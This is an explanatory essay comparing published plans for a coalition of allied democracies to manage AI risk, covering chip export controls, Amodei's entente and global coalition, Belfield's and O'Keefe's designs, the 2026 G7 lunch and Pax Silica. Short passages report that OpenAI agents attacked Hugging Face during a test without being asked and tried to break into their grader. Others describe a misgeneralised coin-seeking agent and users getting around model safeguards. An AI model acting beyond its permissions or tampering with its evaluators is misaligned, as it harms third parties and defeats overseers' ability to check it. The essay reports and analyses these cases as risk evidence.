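# Coalitions of allied democracies as a way out of the acute period of AI risk

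## What the coalition is meant to achieve

The coalition strategy is a proposal for a bloc of allied democracies to pool its computing power and talent, withhold advanced chips from rival states (chiefly China), build the most capable AI systems first, and use the head start to reach a lasting arrangement with everyone else. In nearly every version, the United States leads the coalition because it has most of the computing power and most of the leading AI companies.

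The best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, who calls his version an "entente". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he urged democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. Other countries would join as membership became more attractive, ideally until the whole world belonged. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial stake in this policy.

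A lead over China is only the means. The purpose is to bring a dangerous stretch of history to an end.

### The acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time in which some actor could cause a global catastrophe with advanced AI and nothing reliably prevents it. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) argued that nobody can yet say with much confidence what the best long-run future looks like, and that anyone who rushes to fix one in place will probably get it wrong. It concluded that humanity needs a stable period in which to work the question out. The immediate danger has to end first, because MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under severe time pressure to turn out catastrophically badly.

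MIRI thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, would probably provide the way out. A careful project would use an early, deliberately limited AGI to develop some technology that ended the danger. The project would need tight security, trustworthy command, and a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. It might be a small start-up or a multinational collaboration. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explained that MIRI was describing what it would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well, not its own plan, as some readers had thought.

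*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for MIRI's governance team, lists four dangers from AI: loss of control, misuse, war, and authoritarian lock-in.

Loss of control means AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people cannot stop them. Alignment is the technical work of preventing this by making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or overseers intend. A simple example shows why this is hard. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes an agent that was trained to reach a coin in obstacle courses where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge anyway. It had learned to go right, which during training looked identical to going for the coin.

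A much larger case came in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and that they also tried to break into the system that graded them. People who take such evidence seriously still disagree about how great the risk is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, holds that loss of control is more likely than not under present race conditions, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), denies that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, though he counts it as a real risk. The coalition strategy depends on Amodei being closer to the truth, because reaching such systems a year before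 China is not worth much if building them normally ends in catastrophe.

Catastrophic misuse is a different problem because the AI does what its user tells it to. A terrorist group might use it to make a biological weapon. Amodei expects this danger to come mainly from small actors, because they are the most numerous and need little strength to cause destruction where attack is easier than defence. War is a risk that comes from large actors. Amodei suspects that powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines or blind the satellites that detect missile launches, and a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a motive to strike before that happens.

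Seizure of power, the route to authoritarian lock-in, also requires a strong actor. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, but AI systems might not refuse orders as people sometimes do. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as his first worry here, followed in order by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. So the coalition's members, and the firms they would rely on, are among the actors that could cause the catastrophe.

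### Why time is the currency

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training and running these models takes processing power, or compute, which comes mainly from advanced chips. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as developers add compute and training tasks. Regulators also rely on this relationship. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This threshold is a crude measure of capability, and the paper argues for regulating agents by how autonomously they operate instead. But because chips are physical objects, a state can count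 them and refuse to sell them, which gives the coalition its main source of leverage.

A finished model is much harder to hold on to, because anyone who copies its weights, the learned numbers that training produces, has the model. Convergence Analysis, a research group, contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which only well-resourced states have managed to build. AI models could spread much faster because a thief can copy them once somebody else has paid for the training, and a single theft could erase a lead that took years to build.

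The coalition's lead is the number of months its nearest rival would need to match its best models. Amodei gives several reasons to want a lead, whatever its present size. A lead provides military power, and he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. It may also grow by itself, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Finally, it gives democracies a "buffer" that they can "spend" on building more carefully.

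Only the last of these goals separates the coalition strategy from an ordinary arms race, and it competes with the others because each month spent testing a model gives the rival time to catch up.

### The chain of five links

The strategy has five steps, though advocates seldom spell them out. The members combine, the coalition gains a lead in AI, it uses that lead to work on safety and defence, it offers terms to outsiders, and a settlement with them removes the danger. Each step depends on an empirical assumption.

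The coalition will form and last only if the states it depends on prefer membership to trading with both sides. A few firms in a few countries perform steps in chipmaking that no one else can, so one government that lets its firm sell freely can undo the restraint of all the others. Amodei wants members to remain sovereign, which makes it easier both to join and to leave.

The coalition can gain a lead only if its rival cannot make, smuggle or rent enough good chips, or get by with fewer. The rival must also be unable to copy the coalition's models, either by stealing their weights or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Amodei's proposals of September 2026 cover all of these with controls on chips and equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic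 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Amodei argues that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI very probably falls within those years. If powerful AI takes much longer than he expects, China has time to close the gap.

The lead only helps if somebody slows down while ahead, despite commercial pressure, and has useful work to do in the time gained. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones to come. He argues that today's models are worth studying, and that "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Barnett and Scher are far less hopeful, and think it could take decades of research to understand AI well enough to proceed safely. This may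 be the most important disagreement about the strategy, because export controls are unlikely to produce a lead of decades. If Barnett and Scher are right, the strategy fails at this step even if the alliance works perfectly.

The coalition must also use its lead to build defences. Amodei's list includes AI-run cyberdefence, drones and shared intelligence, all of which must be in place before an attacker has comparable tools.

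Outsiders will accept the coalition's terms only if doing so is better for them than racing, stealing or attacking. They must also believe that a coalition much stronger than they are will keep its promises once it no longer needs their consent. Amodei's method is to make joining steadily more attractive and staying out steadily less attractive, but the Chinese government may well notice the pressure before the benefits. Talks need not wait until the coalition's lead is complete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while maintaining export controls.

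Finally, a settlement has to bind coalition members as well as outsiders. Each side needs a way to check that the other is complying, and the arrangement has to last through changes of government and new technology, including methods that could do the same damage with far fewer chips.

A plan can be more likely to fail than to succeed even when each link in it will probably hold. If each of the five links has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has about a one in three chance of holding (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80 per cent figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these probabilities.

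### The test of success

The strategy has succeeded if, after the settlement, no actor inside or outside the coalition can start a catastrophe unchecked. "Actor" has to include an AI system that has escaped its overseers, or the test would not cover loss of control. The test allows dangerous AI to exist, provided that someone else can notice a dangerous use and stop it in time.

This demanding standard resembles what Convergence Analysis calls existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future with care. Convergence Analysis wants the risk made negligible rather than merely managed because a steady risk of an irreversible disaster compounds. With a constant yearly probability *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the expected wait for disaster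 is 1/*p* years. At one per cent a year, the world has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. At a tenth of a per cent, it has about a 90 per cent chance, and the expected wait is a thousand years, which is within the hundreds or thousands of years that Convergence Analysis asks for. It also asks that the arrangement leave humanity's options open, which rules out a secure world tyranny.

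Winning the race does not meet the test. The United States won the race to build nuclear weapons in 1945 and was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. At the start of this monopoly, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that America use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament on every country unwilling to enter a close military alliance with it and share military secrets. This was in effect a coalition strategy, and Russell accepted that it might take "one or two wars". Albert Einstein rejected preventive war, arguing that even victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and America policing the Soviet Union for generations. The monopoly ended without a settlement and gave way to mutual deterrence, which Convergence Analysis does not count as security because it works only as long as nuclear powers behave rationally.

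Unlike the atomic bomb, AI might act on its own, so a country that wins the AI race may lose control of what it has built. Barnett and Scher list what a leading United States would still have to do: keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, avoid war, avoid building misaligned systems, turn better models into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab at home. In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Bauschard (2026) challenges Amodei on this point, asking which capabilities the leader must lead on, by how much and for how long. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI strong enough to overcome every other source of power.

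Amodei does not claim that a lead is enough. He writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of such systems, and he wants checks on both. His fallback, if the whole world will not join, is a coalition that still leaves democracies in the best position to contain and outcompete repressive regimes. Containment may be better than the alternatives, but it fails the test because a contained rival that keeps building AI out of sight can still lose control of it or start a war.

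### Other candidates for the job

A single state could try to end the acute risk period alone, as in the "US National Project" that Barnett and Scher describe, where the American government races to unilateral control over AI development worldwide. A single company could use its few months of lead for safety work and hope that they are enough. A universal institution would include the rivals from the start and restrict dangerous development everywhere. Barnett and Scher prefer this route, and *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 essay on a plan from the AI Futures Project, similarly calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin.

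These candidates differ in how much time they could provide. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts it at two to nine months for a leading company, one to three years for an effort led by the US government, and about ten years for strong international cooperation. He gives no separate figure for a coalition of allies, but it would presumably be closer to one to three years than to ten, since the main rival would still be outside the coalition and racing.

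*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that many institutions acting together could turn the world from a dangerous path with less extreme risk-taking than one actor making a decisive move, but that they would find it harder to coordinate. A coalition accepts some of that difficulty in the hope of avoiding some of the risk. How much risk it avoids is uncertain. Barnett and Scher give the one-state project a high risk of loss of control, war and lock-in, and a low risk only of misuse, and adding allies does not obviously change the ratings for loss of control and war.

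*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine visions of how the world might get through the transition and finds that a larger American lead over China looks less valuable in those that try to preserve an international balance of power. In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), Martin and colleagues find that seeking a strategic advantage becomes more viable when time is short or alignment is moderately difficult, particularly if international cooperation looks unlikely. They also find that it carries the most intrinsic risk of the three strategies they compare. If alignment proves very hard, they think a global moratorium may become necessary, though they rate it the least viable of the three.

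## Comparing the published plans

Six plans for a coalition of democracies in AI, published between 2023 and 2026, sound similar, but their members would do quite different things. In three of them, the members build AI together. In the other three, each country keeps its own AI companies, and governments coordinate their rules, chip exports and defences. The plans also differ on China, which might eventually share in the benefits, agree to inspections, or stay outside and fall behind, depending on the plan.

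### Plans to build AI together

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped found modern machine learning, published the earliest of the six plans, "AI and Catastrophic Risk", in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023. He proposed a network of independent, non-profit laboratories in several democracies. They would study how to make powerful AI safe and prepare defences in case somebody lost control of a system or illegally built a malicious one. They would keep their most dangerous findings to themselves. Bengio wanted several laboratories, answerable to several governments, because any one of them could go wrong. The network is a safeguard in case prevention fails, and Bengio leaves most of the prevention to regulation and treaties.

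Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a far more ambitious project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He predicted that within a few years the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. He wanted the government to bring in close allies. Britain would contribute the talent at Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their place in the chip supply chain, and other democracies their industry. His precedent was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against others without each other's consent.

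Aschenbrenner also proposed a much wider alliance around this inner one, open to non-democracies. Its members would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the builders would not attack them with it. In exchange, they would give up building it themselves and accept limits on dangerous uses. He would make China an offer too, but only once America was plainly going to win. The United States would share the benefits and stay out of Chinese affairs, and China would accept rules against proliferation. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese government to agree because it would have no better option, and he hoped that an early enough offer would prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage.

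*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; preprint July 2025) contains the most detailed design for joint development, with four institutions that would reinforce one another. National governments would regulate frontier AI at home. An international agency would check their work, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. The fourth institution is the coalition project, a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which would carry out the largest training runs.

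Belfield's list of members includes Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Each has something the project needs. The Netherlands and Taiwan have firms that dominate their steps in chipmaking, Britain and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. All the members have money, which matters because Belfield thought that a single training run in 2030 might use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. The data centre would draw about five gigawatts, as much as a million people use, and would require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. This argument is weaker if companies can raise such sums themselves, and Belfield concedes that the very largest might. He also says there would be much less reason for his scheme if extra compute stopped producing better models, or if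 developers learned to train them on scattered machines.

In Belfield's plan, members would first agree on a small pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance, since companies would already have bought up the current one. They would train one frontier model, assessing risks carefully throughout, and then decide every year or two whether to pay for a bigger cluster. If all went well, chipmakers would begin selling their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else. Rival projects inside the coalition would then have to join the partnership or settle for smaller models, even if no government banned them. Belfield acknowledges that this would reduce perhaps four frontier projects to one, which would make research less varied and concentrate power.

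The partnership would be unequal. The data centres would be on American soil under American security, and the US government would make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who could object or leave. Belfield's preferred precedent is the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which an ally's financial contribution helped determine how much technology it received and how early it got its aircraft. He notes that the programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns. He thinks CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that advocates of joint AI projects often cite, is a poor match because its research has little military use. He is more critical than Aschenbrenner of wartime atomic cooperation, in which Britain and Canada handed over research and some scientists, had no say in decisions, and could not get access to the bomb after the war.

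Belfield argues that the United States should work with allies even though it would make the decisions, partly because it needs their resources and partly because an allied project would be safer than a secret national one. A government that needs its partners' support must give them evidence and reasons, and they can leave if its plan is reckless. It would also struggle to hide a training run from them or to prepare a surprise attack, which should make a rival less afraid. But a rival might equally find a bloc with nearly all the world's advanced chips more frightening than America alone.

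Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements and are not based on measurements. Feasibility could outweigh the other qualities, because a project has no benefits if governments never create it.

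### Plans to coordinate national policies

An easier course is to leave AI development where it is and agree on rules. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that democracies promote peaceful uses of AI and limit its dangers while they still dominate the chip supply chain. By O'Keefe's account, the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of that supply chain's value. The title refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations, in which he said America would take a similar approach to nuclear technology.

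Members of Chips for Peace would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from building or acquiring dangerous systems. O'Keefe designed these commitments to support one another. Sharing benefits would compensate states for the cost of regulation. Because a country with lax rules could undercut everyone else, members would withhold chips and cloud computing from states that refuse to join.

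The regulation would be narrow. Governments would monitor the largest users of cloud computing to find out who was training frontier models, and developers would test those models for specific dangerous capabilities before releasing them. The agreement would not cover models without such capabilities, which each country could regulate as it liked. Members would need common rules on whether and how developers could release dangerous models. O'Keefe left these rules open because researchers did not yet know how to solve every safety problem.

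O'Keefe's proposed benefits might include subsidised access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. He wanted the poorer countries that would receive them to help design the package from the beginning, partly because many of those countries think that similar promises in the nuclear field produced little. But a member that received chips or model weights could leave the agreement and keep them, so the benefits have to be valuable enough to attract a country and hard to keep after leaving. O'Keefe did not claim to know how to achieve both.

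An intergovernmental organisation would publish the common standards, and each state would write them into its own law. Experts from the organisation would inspect members, and members would inspect one another. Both the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, use peer evaluation. Powerful members would also rely on their own intelligence services and diplomats. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe expected export controls to work at first like COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated limits on exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War, but suggested adding procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the strongest members.

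This arrangement requires much less of governments than a joint project does. O'Keefe admits that it works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. Once a government starts building frontier AI for its own army, or treating a company as a national champion, it has to police itself. Expelling a member would also be hardest in those cases, particularly if the member were the United States, because the coalition would have little of its chip supply or AI industry left without it.

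### How the entente became a global coalition

An entente is an understanding between states, usually looser than a formal alliance. The best-known example began in 1904, when Britain and France settled their colonial disputes. Amodei brought the word into the AI debate in October 2024, when he introduced his "entente strategy" in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a footnote, he gave "entente" as the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation that has long advised the US government. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark also credits the name to Amodei and RAND, but he calls the strategy a "suicide race" because he expects AI to escape control before anyone has learned how to align it.

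In Amodei's 2024 plan, a coalition of democracies would gain military superiority by securing its chip supply, scaling up AI quickly and obstructing its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would combine the threat of that superiority with an offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the offer and giving up the competition. Amodei hoped that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed.

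The idea soon had support from outside the AI companies. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, published in December 2024 by Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and colleagues, urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. Jason Matheny, a co-author, was the head of RAND. He and Cuéllar also commented on drafts of Amodei's next plan, so the similarities between these proposals are not independent evidence that the idea is sound.

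Amodei then put more emphasis on how the democracies themselves behave. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the central demand of his January 2026 essay was that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. By June, that demand had become a condition of membership.

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the term "global coalition", never "entente", and gives the coalition six operating goals. Members would control chips, coordinate safety rules, defend one another, share AI's benefits, reject AI-powered repression and cooperate on economic policy. The US government had already started on chips with Pax Silica, a supply-chain pact it launched with several partners in December 2025.

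Some of the other goals have no counterpart in the earlier plans. Amodei thinks that AI might destroy jobs faster than economies can replace them, and that an employment crisis in one country could spread to its trading partners, so he wants members to support one another's economies. Members would also align their medical approval rules so that patients could get drugs developed with AI sooner. Such an arrangement gives states more reasons to join, but it also gives their parliaments more to debate, because it affects far more domestic policy than chip controls do.

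The goal on repression is the most demanding. Members would need safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States. Courts and legislatures would have to oversee autonomous weapons, and governments could not use fully autonomous weapons against their own people. Officials could not get around limits on surveillance by buying personal data in bulk from commercial brokers. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the state would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the state's own. Amodei says American law currently permits the bulk purchases, so the United States, the coalition's leading member, would have to change its law to meet the standard. It would also need a new law for the compulsory safety tests he wants members to coordinate, since he was still asking Congress to adopt them.

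The 2026 essay differs from the 2024 essay in four ways. It no longer calls for scaling quickly. It replaces military superiority with mutual defence, although Amodei still wants democracies to be able to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. It also changes the conditions for joining. In 2024 a country had to support a strategy for promoting democracy, whereas in 2026 a state that is "less naturally aligned" can join if it meets the coalition's standards. That should make it easier to recruit a monarchy with large data centres, for example, provided it really accepts the limits on surveillance. Finally, the 2026 essay drops the demand that adversaries stop competing with the democracies.

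Amodei promises members "full authority" over their own affairs. This is hard to reconcile with strict conditions of membership unless somebody can check that members meet them, and he names no inspectorate and no procedure for expulsion. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a similar criticism, observing that he repeatedly compares AI with nuclear weapons but largely leaves out the institutional lesson of the nuclear age when he turns to international policy. The criticism does not apply to O'Keefe or Belfield, who both borrowed heavily from the IAEA.

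### The plans side by side

| Plan | Who is in | What members pool | What they deny | What outsiders get | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2023 | Independent laboratories in several democracies | Safety research and defensive AI | Their most dangerous findings | Protection from rogue AI | Defences stand ready if regulation and treaties fail |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | An inner alliance of democracies; a wider group that shares benefits | Talent, chips and industry, to build superintelligence | Superintelligence itself | Peaceful benefits and a promise of no attack | China accepts a deal once it is clearly losing |
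| O'Keefe, 2024 | Democracies at the core; most states that accept the rules | Standards, inspections and benefits; no joint development | Chips, cloud computing and high-risk models | Membership on the same conditions | Common regulation; China's place remains open |
| Amodei, 2024 | A growing coalition led by democracies | Supply chains and military strength | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Benefits in return for supporting its strategy | Adversaries give up competing |
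| Belfield, 2024 | The US, allied democracies and leading companies | Money, chips, talent and energy, in one project | Advanced chips and a place in the project | Chips, if inspectors certify their regulation | Arms-control agreements with adversaries |
| Amodei, 2026 | Sovereign democracies, then others that meet the standards | Chips, intelligence, defence and policy; no joint development | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Membership on the same conditions | The whole world joins, or democracies contain the rest |

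Joint development makes a slowdown simpler, because the managers of a single project with a year's lead can spend some of that year on safety without worrying that a competitor inside the coalition will overtake them. Under O'Keefe's plan or Amodei's, several companies go on competing, so a slowdown has to come from regulators in every country that hosts a frontier developer. But a single project leaves nothing to counterbalance its mistakes or abuses of power. Bengio's network of several laboratories with a shared public purpose is meant to avoid both problems, but regulators would still have to stop commercial companies from racing one another.

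All six plans become vague at the last step, the settlement. A settlement would require someone to be able to inspect China's AI projects, and China would need some assurance about the coalition's. Aschenbrenner, and Amodei in 2024, describe what a defeated rival would concede, but not how the winners would verify the concession or why the rival should trust them afterwards.

Belfield goes further and would let adversaries monitor the project, though he considers the risk of espionage too high to let them join. The partnership could give them redacted risk assessments, and perhaps allow inspections, to show that it was not conducting secret training runs. He draws on the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia verified limits on each other's nuclear weapons. But most of his detail is about what the coalition would reveal about itself, and he leaves a full agreement, a "new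 START for AI", to later work.

Two of Belfield's institutions also partly conflict. Unlike present export controls, the Secure Chips Agreement gives China a way to regain access to advanced chips if it accepts international inspection. But if the partnership eventually buys all of the best chips, China could buy only older ones, even if it passed every inspection. Chinese negotiators would presumably want to know which arrangement they were being offered.

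O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies can join Chips for Peace. He notes that China has shown some willingness to prevent an AI catastrophe and is also trying to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, the threat of expulsion will lose most of its force, and the coalition will have to offer something other than chips. Amodei's 2026 plan offers only containment as a fallback if China stays out. His company, Anthropic, expects safety talks with China to have the best chance if America keeps its compute advantage, but improving the chance of talks is still well short of reaching a settlement.

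### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026, at their summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, had a private lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition* reports that President Trump attended with his secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked the leaders for a US-led coalition to set international rules and standards for AI. Most of what is public about their proposal comes from two anonymous people who spoke to CNBC, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, so the many newspapers that repeated it are not independent confirmation.

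Amodei reportedly wanted cooperation on trade in chips and critical components that excluded China, and on the dangers of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He also asked for "structured access" to frontier models, meaning access under agreed conditions, according to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*. That request goes beyond his June essay, which promises members chips, chipmaking equipment and economic benefits but does not mention access to one another's best models.

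The US government had prompted it days earlier by imposing export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, and the company had disabled access to them. The government acted after hearing that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026). Friendly countries learned that the US, which they might follow into a coalition, could cut off their access overnight. Amodei, whose company was still negotiating with the government over the controls, urged the leaders to resist the temptation to split.

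Sam Altman of OpenAI made a more limited proposal for an international forum that would set common testing standards, provide impartial analysis of what AI systems could do, and give governments a place to cooperate. He also wanted every country in the discussion to have AI tools for cyberdefence. InfoCom reports that he and Hassabis both favoured an American-led technical standards body and forum for evaluating models. Because such a body need not deny anything to anyone, it could be useful even without a coalition strategy.

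Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, though his office did not respond to journalists' questions about it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that other leaders accepted that America could lead on standards. Lehane is a named witness, but his company had just asked for such an arrangement. Even if he is right, accepting American leadership on testing is a much smaller step than agreeing to withhold chips from China or to share a defence policy.

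The lunch produced no binding commitments. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, expected progress on access within weeks. He argued that providing access was in America's own interest, because nobody would pay for AI that might stop working at any moment. He also expected that over the following months democracies would set up a platform for discussing AI risks and common standards. Five days after the lunch, InfoCom reported that the leaders still had no final framework for handling frontier models.

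Some of those involved drew a different lesson from the export controls. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, reportedly stressed that democracies need access to AI models to protect their critical infrastructure. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, said that one of the main issues was how countries could secure an AI supply chain they controlled. Mensch has a commercial interest in raising this question because he sells an alternative to American models, but governments also had reason to ask it, since Washington had just switched off Anthropic's models.

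## Recruiting members and keeping them

Washington's June block on Anthropic's models gave every potential ally reason to ask what membership in a US-led coalition would be worth. The answer matters most in the few countries that control a chokepoint, a step in the chip supply chain that only one or a few firms can perform. The coalition strategy depends on those countries joining and giving up valuable sales to China for years.

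### Three grounds for admission

A state may be worth recruiting because it controls a chokepoint, because it is a democracy, or because other members can trust it with secrets. A state that qualifies on one of these grounds often does not qualify on all three, although the phrase "allied democracies" suggests that it would.

New Zealand is a democracy and belongs to Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries, but it supplies nothing that chipmakers could not get elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates has energy and a lot of state money to invest, but it is a federation of monarchies, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts among the "wealthy dictatorships" that want a major role in frontier AI. The Netherlands is a democracy with perhaps the most valuable chokepoint of all. Even so, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the Dutch machine maker ASML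 in June that Washington feared one of the company's best machines had ended up in China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). ASML denied this, and nobody has published evidence for the claim.

The three grounds for choosing members matter for different parts of the strategy. Control of chokepoints lets the coalition withhold chips from a rival. Democratic government is supposed to keep the coalition from becoming the kind of tyranny it was formed to prevent. Trustworthiness with secrets hardly matters if members only coordinate their exports, but becomes essential once they share model weights or dangerous research.

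A coalition could therefore admit different states to different activities, as Aschenbrenner proposed with his inner and outer alliances. But states in the outer group can object to their placement. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. India, Singapore and the UAE were in the second tier and objected to staying at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. The Trump administration later withdrew the framework.

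### The smallest coalition that could work

Five states control the main chokepoints in the AI supply chain. Computable's *Nederland sluit zich aan bij Pax Silica* (2026) credits the United States with AI models, AI chips and design software; Japan with materials and machines; and South Korea and Taiwan with chips and advanced manufacturing. It credits the Netherlands with ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips.

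To find the smallest workable coalition, one can remove each of these states in turn and ask what would go wrong.

| State | What its firms supply | What happens if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, design software, chipmaking machines and most frontier models | The coalition has no lead to use |
| Netherlands | EUV machines, and most of the older lithography machines | China can buy the machines it most lacks |
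| Japan | Specialised chemicals, silicon wafers and chipmaking machines | Japanese firms can replace some of the equipment that American and Dutch firms withhold |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need | China can buy that memory, and the coalition runs short of it |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced AI chips, made by TSMC | The coalition loses its main factory, and China can place orders there |

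The coalition needs different members to make its own chips than to stop China from making them. Making its own requires members that together cover every step of the supply chain. It could in principle stop China by withholding a single step that China cannot replace, so the Dutch government could do a great deal by itself by refusing to license exports of EUV machines. But China can also buy finished chips, or make weaker ones with older equipment. Several countries sell those chips and that equipment, so all of them have to restrict sales.

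The smallest coalition that could maintain the chip controls is the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Each has something close to a veto, because the others cannot easily replace it. A stricter count would add Germany, because the German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines. Britain, Canada and Australia could contribute researchers, energy, minerals or intelligence, but the controls would survive without them.

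This list will change over time. A new Japanese lithography machine would make the Netherlands less important, and a large enough American chip industry would do the same to Taiwan. A Taiwanese government might reasonably worry about that, since its usefulness to Washington helps protect it.

The coalition also depends on minerals that none of the five has in sufficient quantity. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. The Atlantic Council warns that the members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact, still rely on outsiders for raw minerals. The coalition puts pressure on China by withholding machines, and China can do the same to a chokepoint state by withholding materials.

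### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a real coalition so far. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026. India became the tenth signatory on 20 February, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026), and the Philippines became the thirteenth in April.

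The largest expansion came in June, when the Netherlands signed and the European Commission signed on behalf of the European Union. The Dutch had attended the launch but waited until they could act with their European partners. By August the Pax Silica declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). News reports sometimes include a list of 35 countries, but that list belongs to a separate statement on AI opportunity.

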